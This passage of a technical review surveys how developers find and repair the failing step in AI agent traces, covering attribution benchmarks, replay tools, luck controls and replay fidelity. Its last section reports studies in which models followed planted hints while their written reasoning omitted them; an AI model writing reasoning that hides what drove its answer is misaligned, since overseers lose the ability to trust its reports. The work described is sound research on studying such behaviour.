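In Chen and colleagues' tests, whole-trace reading identified the correct step in 28.1% of traces when the right answer to the task was available, compared with 16.7% for step-by-step reading and 12.9% for binary search. Developers often lack the right answer, and without it the figures fell to 22.7%, 12.5% and 9.1%. But binary search did best of the three in later tests on Who&When.

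### Constraints and trained tracers

All three methods let the model decide what to look for. AgentRx, a 2026 system, instead derives constraints that a run should satisfy, checks the trace for violations, and gives the confirmed violations to a language model, which picks the step that caused the failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes an accompanying AgentRx dataset of 115 failed runs with human labels, covering software interfaces, incident management, and open-ended work with web pages and files.

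How well the method works depends on how well its constraints capture the question. For the footbridge question, a useful constraint would be that any designer named in the chain must have designed the present bridge, which step 4 violates. A looser constraint, that every name must appear in a retrieved page, would miss the error because Lund's name is on page B.

Another option is to train a model to find the faulty step, but this needs many labelled traces, and the TRAIL annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to label each one. Zhang and colleagues instead generated more than 2,000 labelled failures automatically, using runs from six multi-agent systems.

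Some of the labels came from failed runs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received the right solution and proposed a small correction to each step in turn, without giving the solution away. The software reran the rest of the chain after each correction and labelled the first step whose correction led to success. For the other labels, the software corrupted a random step in a successful run, reran the rest, and kept the run if it now failed.

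Labels from failed runs may point to a step that is too early, because a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose that one in five reruns from before step 4 of the footbridge chain names Moe and succeeds, whatever the correction was. The algorithm will then stop too soon, at step 1 or step 2, in $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of cases. Rerunning each correction several times would reduce the problem but take more computation.

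Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent, and half depended on how close the predicted step $\hat{t}$ was to the labelled step $t^{*}$:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^{*})^2}{2}\right).$$

A guess one step away from the label earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away earned 14%. The model received no reward if its reply was in the wrong format.

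### DeFA and the film rankings

Later steps in a chain often repeat an earlier error, so a debugger has to separate the step that introduced the error from those that passed it on. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that maps how steps depend on one another before choosing one as the source of the error.

In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieved a ranking table. At step 16, the Assistant agent compared the two rankings. Step 19 gave the resulting count as five, but the correct count was six.

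DeFA first shortens very long steps. A language model then works out the trace's conventions, such as which messages are tool requests and which are results. An ordinary program uses these conventions to link each request to its result and each delegated task to the work that carried it out.

Next, DeFA divides a long trace into segments and tries to keep linked steps together. When the model examines one segment, it receives that segment in full and a summary of each of the others, in their original order, so it also has the context from before and after.

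The model then looks for steps that use the content of earlier ones. Assistant's comparison at step 16 used the table from step 12, and step 19 repeated Assistant's count. These connections and the links between requests and results form the event dependency graph.

Given this graph, the model goes through every step and lists those that may have violated the task's requirements. For each listed step, it traces where the step's information came from and whether later steps continued, amplified or corrected the effect. Tracing can also add steps that were not on the original list. This produces the failure propagation graph, which contains the path 12 → 16 → 19 in the film example.

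Finally, a language model compares the steps in this second graph. For each plausible cause, it judges whether the agent could have acted correctly and whether the correct action would have led to success. The table from step 12 correctly listed *Demon Slayer* tenth among the domestic films, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below. At step 16, Assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead and so missed a shared film. Step 19 only repeated the resulting count. DeFA chose step 16, matching the human label.

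The footbridge error has a similar structure, with accurate pages at step 3 and a misreading at step 4. DeFA would need to link step 4 to step 3 and detect that page A contained the right name. It does not rerun the chain, so it only predicts what a correction would have achieved.

Deng and colleagues removed each part of the method to measure its contribution. On Who&When, with the model GLM-5.2, the full method identified the right step in 52.7% of traces. Accuracy fell to 44.6% without segments and to 36.4% without either graph. In another test, they kept the same candidate steps but hid the propagation links from the model that made the final choice. Accuracy fell to 40.2%, so the links helped with choosing among candidates as well as finding them. The correct step was among the candidates in 83.2% of traces, so most of the remaining errors came from the final choice.

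### How accuracy has improved

Who&When, published in 2025, is a benchmark of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang and colleagues reported that leading models at the time generally identified the step that caused the failure in less than 10% of cases. Part of the difficulty came from the prompt. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps explicitly and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions in *DoVer*, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-crafted part of the benchmark rose from 6% to 24%.

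Zhang and colleagues' trained tracer scored 20.7% on the hand-crafted part, compared with 17.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7% for Qwen3-8B before training. On the other part, which comes from automatically generated systems, the tracer scored 42.9%, Claude 40.7% and Qwen3-8B 4.0%. Across both parts, the tracer was right about 36% of the time. Training clearly helped the small model, but the tracer's lead over Claude is less certain, since the hand-crafted part has only 58 traces and the two differ there by only two traces.

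In 2026, Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with seven other methods, though not with AgenTracer's model. They ran each method with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all of Who&When and on 300 text traces from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs with deliberately inserted errors. The ranges below cover the three models, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within three steps |
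|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 14.7–17.9 | 60.9–72.8 | 68.3–71.7 | 89.3–91.7 |
| Step by step | 22.3–27.2 | 59.2–60.9 | 66.0–71.7 | 86.7–87.7 |
| Binary search | 31.5–37.5 | 60.9–64.7 | 64.3–70.3 | 91.7–92.7 |
| AgentRx | 35.9–39.7 | 64.7–67.9 | 63.7–69.0 | 89.3–93.3 |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7 | 69.0–71.7 | 76.3–80.3 | 92.7–95.3 |

On Who&When, the best of the seven other methods scored between 39.1% and 43.5%, depending on the model, and DeFA scored 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points higher. With GLM-5.2, DeFA made about 8.7 model calls per trace, compared with 6.9 for its closest competitor.

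DeFA's advantage almost disappears if finding a step close to the labelled one is good enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plain whole-trace reading picked a step within three steps of the label in 72.8% of Who&When traces, and DeFA did so in 69.0%. A developer who is willing to read a few neighbouring steps may gain little from the more complicated method, although three steps cover much of a short trace.

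Accuracy also falls as traces get longer. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Many research chains fall in the longer range. Steps in these benchmarks are agents' turns, and the traces come mostly from teams of agents, so the figures may not apply exactly to a single agent that searches.

Finding the step is also easier than classifying the error. On the Pro traces, DeFA assigned the right error type in 34.0% to 41.0% of cases, about half as often as it found the right step.

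### What inserted errors can test

Plain whole-trace reading scored 15% to 18% on Who&When and 68% to 72% on the Pro traces, with the same three models. The way Pro built its traces probably explains much of this difference. Pro replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and inserted an error there. Because everything before that point came from a successful run, the inserted error is normally both the first serious error and the decisive step. A debugger that reports the first serious mistake will therefore often be right on these traces. In a natural failure, it would first have to set aside several harmless mistakes like those in TRAIL.

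The inserted errors may also be easy to spot if they do not resemble what the agent would have written. Trace length is another likely factor, since Deng and colleagues treat 6 to 8 steps as intermediate for the Pro traces and 11 to 32 for Who&When. The Pro benchmark also accepts more than one answer for some traces.

Some of the gap may come from debuggers miscounting steps. On Who&When with GLM-5.2, accepting answers within one step of the label raised the accuracy of whole-trace reading from 17.9% to 46.7%, but raised DeFA's only from 52.7% to 57.1%. The large increase for whole-trace reading suggests that the model often found the right place but gave the wrong step number, which would fit Ma and colleagues' success with numbered steps. This allowance still leaves a gap of 33–37 percentage points between the two benchmarks for whole-trace reading, down from 52–56.

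High scores on inserted errors therefore don't show that a debugger can handle natural failures, or reliably show which method handles them better. With GLM-5.2, AgentRx was more than twice as accurate as whole-trace reading on Who&When (38.6% versus 17.9%), but slightly less accurate on the Pro traces (68.0% versus 69.7%).

Inserted errors still have an important advantage, because their creators know where each one is without relying on annotators' judgment. They can also be hard to find. Pothuru and colleagues planted false facts in retrieved documents. Each one fitted the rest of its document, and the agent's later reasoning could still be sound. For chains that include searches, such errors may be a better test than a corrupted thought or tool call.

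### When there is no single culprit

A benchmark that accepts only one step per trace as the correct answer assumes that each failure has a single decisive step. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 Who&When traces that came from GAIA to check this assumption, and judged that 14 had uncertain labels. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of those 14 traces and 53% of the other 15. GPT-4o agreed in 24% and 44%, respectively.

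They found three reasons for the uncertainty, and some traces had more than one. In nine traces, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In one of these, the agents tried to find a web page first by scrolling and later by using a calendar, making four attempts in all. Correcting an error in any of these attempts might have been enough to prevent the failure.

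In five traces, two agents shared the fault. During the calendar attempt, for example, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. In seven traces, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

The gap between 7% and 53% suggests that wrong or arbitrary labels make newer models look less capable than they are. But the sample is small, and Ma and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing the models' answers with the labels. If a model's disagreement made them more likely to question a label, how they sorted the traces would explain part of the gap. Uncertain labels are also not the whole problem, since GPT-5 still failed on nearly half of the other traces.

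Other annotators have disagreed too. According to Ma and colleagues, the original annotators of Who&When were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and initially disagreed on about 20%. In TraceElephant, agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Agreement can be much higher when the question is coarser. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929 on the category of failure in software-engineering tasks, using a scheme that separates agents' mistakes from defects in the tasks.

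*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting several answers to the question of which step caused a failure. It argues that analysts can reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

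For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts independently reviewed every step of 289 runs. They marked each step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. All three marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two marked another 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

Despite these figures, the experts may have agreed about the main cause in most runs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would add many steps that the others considered minor. The percentages also leave out the steps that none of the three marked, even though they agreed on those.

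MP-Bench ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them. To produce a comparable ranking, a model reads each trace several times, and the software ranks the steps by how often the model named them. The score, called nDCG, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. One version first computes

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model ranked in place $i$. It then divides the result by the highest value that any ranking could achieve, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

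Suppose all three experts mark step 4 of the footbridge chain and one also marks step 1. A model that ranks step 1 first and step 4 second gets a DCG of $0.33 + 0.63 = 0.96$. The best possible value is 1.21, so the model scores 0.80 even though it ranks the less important step first. That score is reasonable if the developer will check both steps, but too generous if they will check only one.

On the hand-crafted agent systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model by this measure, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the automatically generated systems, whose traces were much shorter, GPT-5.1 scored 0.81 compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. Combining one reading from each of three models gave better results than combining three readings from one model.

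From these results, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at failure attribution than they are. The evidence is incomplete because the new benchmark changed the traces, labels, scoring and some of the models at once. Evaluating the same answers with both scoring methods would show how much of the improvement comes from accepting several steps.

Defenders of a single answer can also argue that, under the definition, only the earliest of several possible repairs counts. In the footbridge chain, correcting either step 4 or step 5 could have prevented the failure, so step 4 gets the label. This makes the label unique but leaves out step 5, which may be easier for the developer to fix.

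In other cases, no single correction fixes the answer. If a question asks for the founding years of two firms and the model gets both wrong, correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong. The developer needs to correct both steps, but a benchmark with one label per trace cannot mark both.

Other researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues' rule about checkers settles some disputes in advance, and *Who&When Pro* avoids most of them by using errors that were inserted deliberately. Ma and colleagues change the suspected step and rerun the system. Reruns can help settle whether correcting step 1 would have prevented the footbridge chain's failure, but analysts who disagree about whether leaving out "present" was a mistake first have to agree on what a correct step would have been.

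## Editing a step and running the chain again

Blaming step 4 of the footbridge chain is only a hypothesis until someone corrects that step and runs the chain again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a position paper, argues that a label assigned by reading a finished trace can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It cites MAST, a list of 14 failure modes based on 150 traces. According to the MAST study, verification failures were frequent even in successful runs, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

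The test begins with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one step. A *replay* then runs the chain again from that step, keeping everything before it. The position paper also calls for a control, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with a history that differs only in the factor given in the explanation. For the footbridge chain, one set of replays would continue from "the designer is Moe" and the other from "the designer is Lund".

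A model that agrees with others about where a run went wrong may still fail to fix it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 models diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop. Each model named a step and a replacement action, and the software tested the replacement by replay. Models that more often picked the step most other models chose tended to propose better replacements, but the rank correlation was only 0.43. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on agreement and eighth on repair, although no difference in repair between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

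### What a developer can change

A developer can edit any step of a chain, and each edit tests a different hypothesis.

| Item changed | Example in the footbridge chain | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Step 4 becomes "the designer is Moe" | The wrong choice of designer led to the wrong answer |
| Query | Step 5 becomes "Ida Moe's employer" | The right search would have been enough, even after the wrong thought |
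| Retrieved result | Step 3 returns page A without page B | The model would not have chosen Lund without page B |
| Plan | Before step 1, the plan says to list every bridge at the lock with its date | The model needed to separate the two bridges first |
| Instruction to a sub-agent | A main agent asks for the designer "of the bridge that stands there now" | The original instruction was too vague |

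The model wrote steps 4 and 5 in a single call, so a developer who changes the thought must also delete the old query, or the software will still search for Lund. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the developer can't edit the thought and has to change the query or add a message instead. Researchers also edit thoughts for a different purpose, to test whether the written reasoning determines the answer.

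### Tools for rewinding a chain

To replay a chain from a given step, the software needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state at that step. Without one, developers have to start again from the beginning. Five developers at Microsoft described this problem in interviews for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). To test a fix for a late error, they had to wait for the whole run, and the error did not always recur.

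Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before each message. A user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue. The original conversation remains, and the new one appears beside it as a separate branch.

AGDebugger restores an agent's state only approximately. For a web-browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of programs running in the page or on the remote server. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough", since the agent will look at the page again before it acts.

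Fourteen people from the same company tested AGDebugger on two GAIA tasks that a team of five agents consistently failed. One task asked how many at bats a certain baseball player had in the 1977 season. In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger to a version without resets, but they described the errors equally well with both.

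In the second part, eight people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but were often unsure whether an edit had worked. One person resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarizing a whole page.

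Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the conversation. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits have less influence because the model may attend more to the older messages. An early reset also makes the agents redo more of the task, which gives them more chances to avoid the error by luck. Two successes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two similar features in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Replay continues from a checkpoint with nothing changed, and fork continues from a checkpoint with an edited state. One example changes the search query in a saved tool call and continues from there. With both features, the steps before the checkpoint do not run again. LangChain warns that later model calls and requests to other services do run again and may return different results. A replay from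 just before step 4 could therefore produce "the designer is Moe" without any edit.

### Testing hypotheses automatically

AGDebugger relies on a person to choose each edit. Ma and colleagues adapted it so that language models could do this instead. Their system, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), has four stages:

1. A model splits the trace into separate attempts at the task, each starting where the agents made a new plan.
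2. For each attempt, a model names the step and agent that it suspects, and explains why.
3. A model turns this hypothesis into an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions to another agent.
4. The software restores the state before the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times.

Splitting the trace lets DoVer test several hypotheses about one failure, so it doesn't have to choose a single cause when the right label is uncertain.

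The failure logs published with Who&When contain messages but not the state needed for a replay, so Ma and colleagues ran the tasks again with Magentic-One and GPT-4o and collected new failures with checkpoints. They counted a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeeded. For the other hypotheses, a model judged whether the agents had carried out the edit and how many of up to five milestones they had reached. If at least two replays carried out the edit, the hypothesis was partly confirmed when they also made more than 20% additional progress, and refuted when they did not. All other cases were inconclusive.

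| Tasks | Edits tested | Edited runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

DoVer turned about 18% to 28% of the edited runs into successes, and confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of its hypotheses. With a different agent framework on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 49% of the edited runs succeeded. These success rates are per edited run. Each AssistantBench or GAIA task received between 2.5 and 4 edits on average, so the share of tasks with at least one success may be higher.

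In one refuted case, a question about a train timetable, the hypothesis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit was an instruction to open it. The agent had already opened that file, and when it followed the instruction, the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web agent could only scroll one screen at a time and never got there. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

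A refutation can be wrong if the chain contains a second error, because correcting the first one leaves the answer wrong. A confirmation can also be wrong. Suppose an edit does nothing and the agents succeed one time in five anyway. At least two of three runs will then succeed with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 0.10,$$

which is not far below the 15% to 16% of hypotheses that DoVer confirmed on the harder tasks. The actual rate of lucky successes is unknown. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticize the final answer and then revise it, neither of which repaired any of the 26 failed tasks in the GAIA set with all levels. But both methods begin at the end of the chain, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if they had restarted at the suspected step with nothing changed.

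Replay can also improve failure attribution. On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues had an agent propose candidate steps from the full trace, then rerun the system from those steps to check them. Its accuracy in finding the labelled step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 traces. When the agent was not given the right answer to the task, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%, or about three more traces. The gain may be small because replay can only check steps the agent has already proposed. The labels also follow TraceElephant's rule about later checkers, so the agent could pick a step where an edit repairs the run and still be marked wrong.

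### Repairing a search chain

Doctor-RAG uses its coverage test to diagnose a failed search chain, then chooses a repair based on the type of error. Jiao and colleagues measured how often each repair produced an exact match with the reference answer. The rates below are for the ReAct agent on HotpotQA and on MuSiQue, whose questions need longer chains of reasoning.

| Error | Repair | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
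|---|---|---|---|
| Format, evidence complete | Rewrite the answer only | 43.4% | 61.5% |
| Format, evidence incomplete | Rewrite the answer only | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Reasoning | Keep the steps before the error and all retrieved documents, then reason again without searching | 60.7% | 100.0% |
| Retriever | Keep the steps before the error, reword the earlier queries, retrieve more documents per query and answer again | 39.8% | 17.3% |
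| Search | Keep the steps before the error, write a new plan, then search and reason again | 27.2% | 9.0% |

The 100% probably comes from very few chains. The footbridge failure is a search error, the type with the lowest repair rate on MuSiQue and one of the two lowest on HotpotQA. Doctor-RAG would keep steps 1 to 3 and have the model write a plan for the rest. That would work only if the model didn't confuse the two bridges again while writing the plan.

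Jiao and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. A plain rerun discards the failed chain and starts again. Step-wise retry checks the steps in order and regenerates everything after the first bad one. RAG-Critic, an earlier system, identifies a broad type of error and plans a new sequence of actions. The results below are for ReAct with the model Qwen3-8B, and the last column is the token count divided by the repair rate.

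| Method | Failures repaired | Tokens per failure | Tokens per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-RAG | 26.1% | 5,261 | about 20,000 |
| Plain rerun | 15.7% | 8,113 | about 52,000 |
| Step-wise retry | 11.5% | 9,927 | about 86,000 |
| RAG-Critic | 17.9% | 15,610 | about 87,000 |

Doctor-RAG also repaired more failures than a plain rerun in all eight other combinations of agent and model. This comparison is important because a second attempt can fix some failures without any diagnosis. Here the plain rerun fixed more than half as many as Doctor-RAG did.

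To estimate how many failures Doctor-RAG could repair with perfect diagnosis, Jiao and colleagues gave it the correct error type and location. With ReAct, it repaired 39.4% of failures on HotpotQA, 29.3% on the 2Wiki dataset, and 13.1% on MuSiQue. These rates average 27.3%, only about one percentage point above the 26.1% it achieved with its own diagnoses, assuming that both tests used Qwen3-8B, as the nearly identical token counts imply. Because most failures remained even with perfect diagnosis, the larger obstacle seems to be the repairs themselves, or the model that carries them out, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that better diagnosis is the more promising way to improve the system.

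The tests included only chains whose answers Jiao and colleagues already knew to be wrong. A deployed system doesn't have that information, and a repair can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. Repairing 26.1% of its failures would add about 10 percentage points to its accuracy. But if the system tried to repair every chain and spoiled 17% of the right answers, it would lose that gain.

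Doctor-RAG corrects one answer, but the agent may make the same mistake on the next question. A lasting fix has to change the agent's prompt, tools or settings, which no participant in the AGDebugger study attempted. FlowFixer makes such changes to workflows that people assemble from ready-made components. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of failures. Before testing any edits, it screens out those that would conflict with the rest of the workflow, which reduces the number of test runs.

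### Luck, and how to control for it

A replay can succeed by luck even if the edit did nothing, and how often this happens varies widely. Plain reruns repaired between 5.6% and 16.7% of failures in Jiao and colleagues' tests, and Canale and Soulis cite another system, SymTrace, where unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline repair rate on their own chain rather than take it from another study.

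Suppose a developer replays the footbridge chain 20 times from step 4 without an edit, and 3 runs answer 1987. With the edit, 8 of 20 do. If the edit made no difference, the 11 successes would be spread at random over the 40 runs. Fisher's exact test gives the chance that at least 8 of them would fall among the edited runs:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{k=8}^{11}\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}} \approx 0.08.$$

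The rise in the success rate from 15% to 40% suggests that the edit helped, but luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in 13. With twice as many runs and the same rates (6 of 40 against 16 of 40), that chance would fall to about one in 100. Trying many edits makes a lucky result more likely, so a developer who has tested edits to ten steps should test the best edit again with fresh runs.

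The control must start at the same step as the edit. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when replayed. Without an edit, these runs succeeded 3.5% of the time on average when replayed from their first irreversible action, such as a refund, but 27.7% of the time when replayed from a random step. One likely reason is that some of the random steps came earlier, so the agent could redo more of its work. Another is that Canale and Soulis selected the failures using only five replays each, which would let in some runs that had just been unlucky.

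Their score for an edit subtracts the control:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{edit}} - s_{\text{control}}}{5},$$

where $s_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of successes in five runs with the replacement action, and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the number in five runs that repeat the agent's original action at the same step. The best of the 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points on average. Replaying random steps with the original action scored −0.6, close to the zero that an edit with no effect should get.

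This control keeps the original step and measures how often the chain recovers from it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the model write the step again and measures how the outcomes shift. In the footbridge chain, every control run would keep "the designer is Lund". If the model rewrote the step, some runs would name Moe, and the proportion that still named Lund would show how often the model makes the mistake. A developer should decide which to measure before comparing the numbers.

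A test that takes less compute reruns only one step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that rerunning a whole task takes a lot of compute and is hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. It instead edits the context of one decision. A developer could restate the full question before step 4, run only that step 20 times and count how often the model names Moe. This would not show whether the chain then reaches 1987.

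### Edits that prove too little

An edit can succeed because it gives away the answer. If the developer changes step 4 to "the designer is Moe, who worked for Strandverk, founded in 1987", the chain will probably end in 1987, but the developer will learn little about step 4. Changing step 7 to "1987" would always succeed. A fair edit contains only information available to the model at that point. "The designer is Moe" is fair because page A was already in the context. Someone who has seen the right answer may leak it accidentally, so it helps if a person or model that hasn't seen it writes the correction.

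Canale and Soulis limited leaks by allowing one replacement action and deleting free-text fields such as the reason for a refund. Limiting leaks is harder in search chains because a query is free text. "Year Strandverk was founded" is a valid query, but it reveals the firm.

Different edits can repair the same failure. In one 44-step run from ReplayRCA, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the recorded failure was a missing or incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five replays succeeded, compared with one of five in the control. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five replays succeeded, compared with none of five in the control. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and no replays succeeded, compared with three in the control.

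A successful edit at step 43 therefore doesn't show that step 43 was decisive. The agent may have missed something at step 34, so the developer would need to test that step too. With five runs each, the evidence is still weak, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.08 for three successes against none. If the goal is only to repair the run, the edit at step 43 is enough.

### When the replay starts from a different state

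A replay is a fair test only if the restored state matches the original. Liu and Lu (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 2026) checked this with 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. They reran the recorded code without calling a model, so any differences came from the environment.

With the original settings, as far as these could be reconstructed, 42 of the 71 runs reproduced their printed outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text about when a login expired. When printed outputs were ignored, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. A live agent might still react to the changed text, so ignoring it is safe only when the later actions are fixed in advance.

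Two reconstructions can also differ even when their outputs match. In one case, two reconstructions had printed the same outputs and had identical databases, but one had received a new token at each login and the other had received the same token every time. Liu and Lu then logged out of both with the current token and tried the first token again. It still worked in the reconstruction that had received new tokens, but failed in the other. A developer testing an edit in one of these reconstructions could have attributed an effect of this difference to the edit.

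Search results can also change between the original run and the replay. Saving every result and returning it whenever the chain repeats a query works for the unedited runs, but an edited chain usually sends new queries. The original footbridge chain never searched for Moe's employer, so that search would have to use the live web, and the edited runs would then have newer information than the control runs. Running both sets live during the same period is fairer, though it can't recreate the web as it was during the original run.

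The model's own computation can vary as well. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers to the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. According to a passage Willison quotes on his blog, the main cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. A different batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0 on a computer, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

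These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first, and everything after that token may differ. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes a test by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. A short thought might therefore come out the same every time, but a chain of many thousands of tokens probably would not. Developers who run their own models can use code whose results do not depend on batch size. Others need repeated runs even at temperature zero.

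### Fixed collections of documents

Researchers can keep changes in the web from affecting a rerun by using a fixed collection of documents. *CAFE* (2026) explains that BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions for web research, relies on live search, which limits reproducibility. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced live search with a fixed set of documents and a shared local retriever. According to *CORE* (2026), it has 830 questions and 100,195 web documents, including the supporting evidence and misleading pages chosen to resemble it. An edited chain can send any query, and every query searches the same documents.

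With a fixed collection, a developer can also check whether it contained a relevant document when a search failed. But 100,195 documents are far fewer than an agent searches on the web, so a new query may find the right page more easily. *CORE* also uses a version of the benchmark with about 553 million documents from a collection that other researchers built independently. Neither version helps with a failure that a user reported from the live web, unless the developer saved the pages and can add others that an edited chain might need.

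### Actions that a replay cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the outside world. If the agent has sent an email, AGDebugger can return it to the moment before, but the recipient still has the message, and the replay may send a second one. LangGraph repeats any requests to other services that come after the checkpoint, so replaying a chain that places an order 40 times could place 40 orders.

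Most steps in a search chain only read information, so replaying one is safer than replaying the actions of an agent that handles refunds. But research agents may also fill in forms, post questions or use up a paid allowance of searches. Before replaying such a chain, the developer can replace the tools that take these actions with simulated ones that return a plausible result and change nothing. Canale and Soulis could safely replay refunds and emails because their whole shop was a simulation. Before each test, their software reran the recorded actions and checked that every result matched the original exactly.

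## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning that was used

Replaying the footbridge chain with a corrected step 4 can show that the thought "the designer is Lund" led to the wrong answer, but not why the model wrote that thought. Even if the thought includes a reason, the model generated that reason too, and something else may have led it to choose Lund.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the model's next step or answer. It differs from correctness (whether the reasoning is right), plausibility (whether a reader finds it convincing) and completeness (whether it mentions everything that influenced the model).

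Suppose step 4 had read "Page B names Lund, so the designer is Lund", and removing page B would lower the probability of naming Lund from 0.80 to 0.10, as in the leave-one-out example. The thought would be incorrect, and incomplete because it leaves out page A, but it would be largely faithful because page B did determine the choice. Now suppose the model had learned Lund's name in training and would name him with probability 0.78 even without page B. The same thought would be unfaithful, because the model relied on memory rather than page B. A developer can't tell the two cases apart by reading the trace, since the wording is identical.

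Some work on search agents uses "faithful" to mean consistent between steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) calls a query faithful if it follows from a gap identified in the preceding thought, a thought faithful if it makes valid use of the results just retrieved, and an answer faithful if the knowledge gathered in the chain supports it. In the footbridge chain, step 5 passes the first test and step 4 fails the second. But a model that could already answer the question without searching could still search for the answer, summarize the page accurately and pass all three tests, even if the page had no influence on its answer.

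### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding an influence they control. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which suggested answers influenced models that never mentioned them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) reported that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models did.

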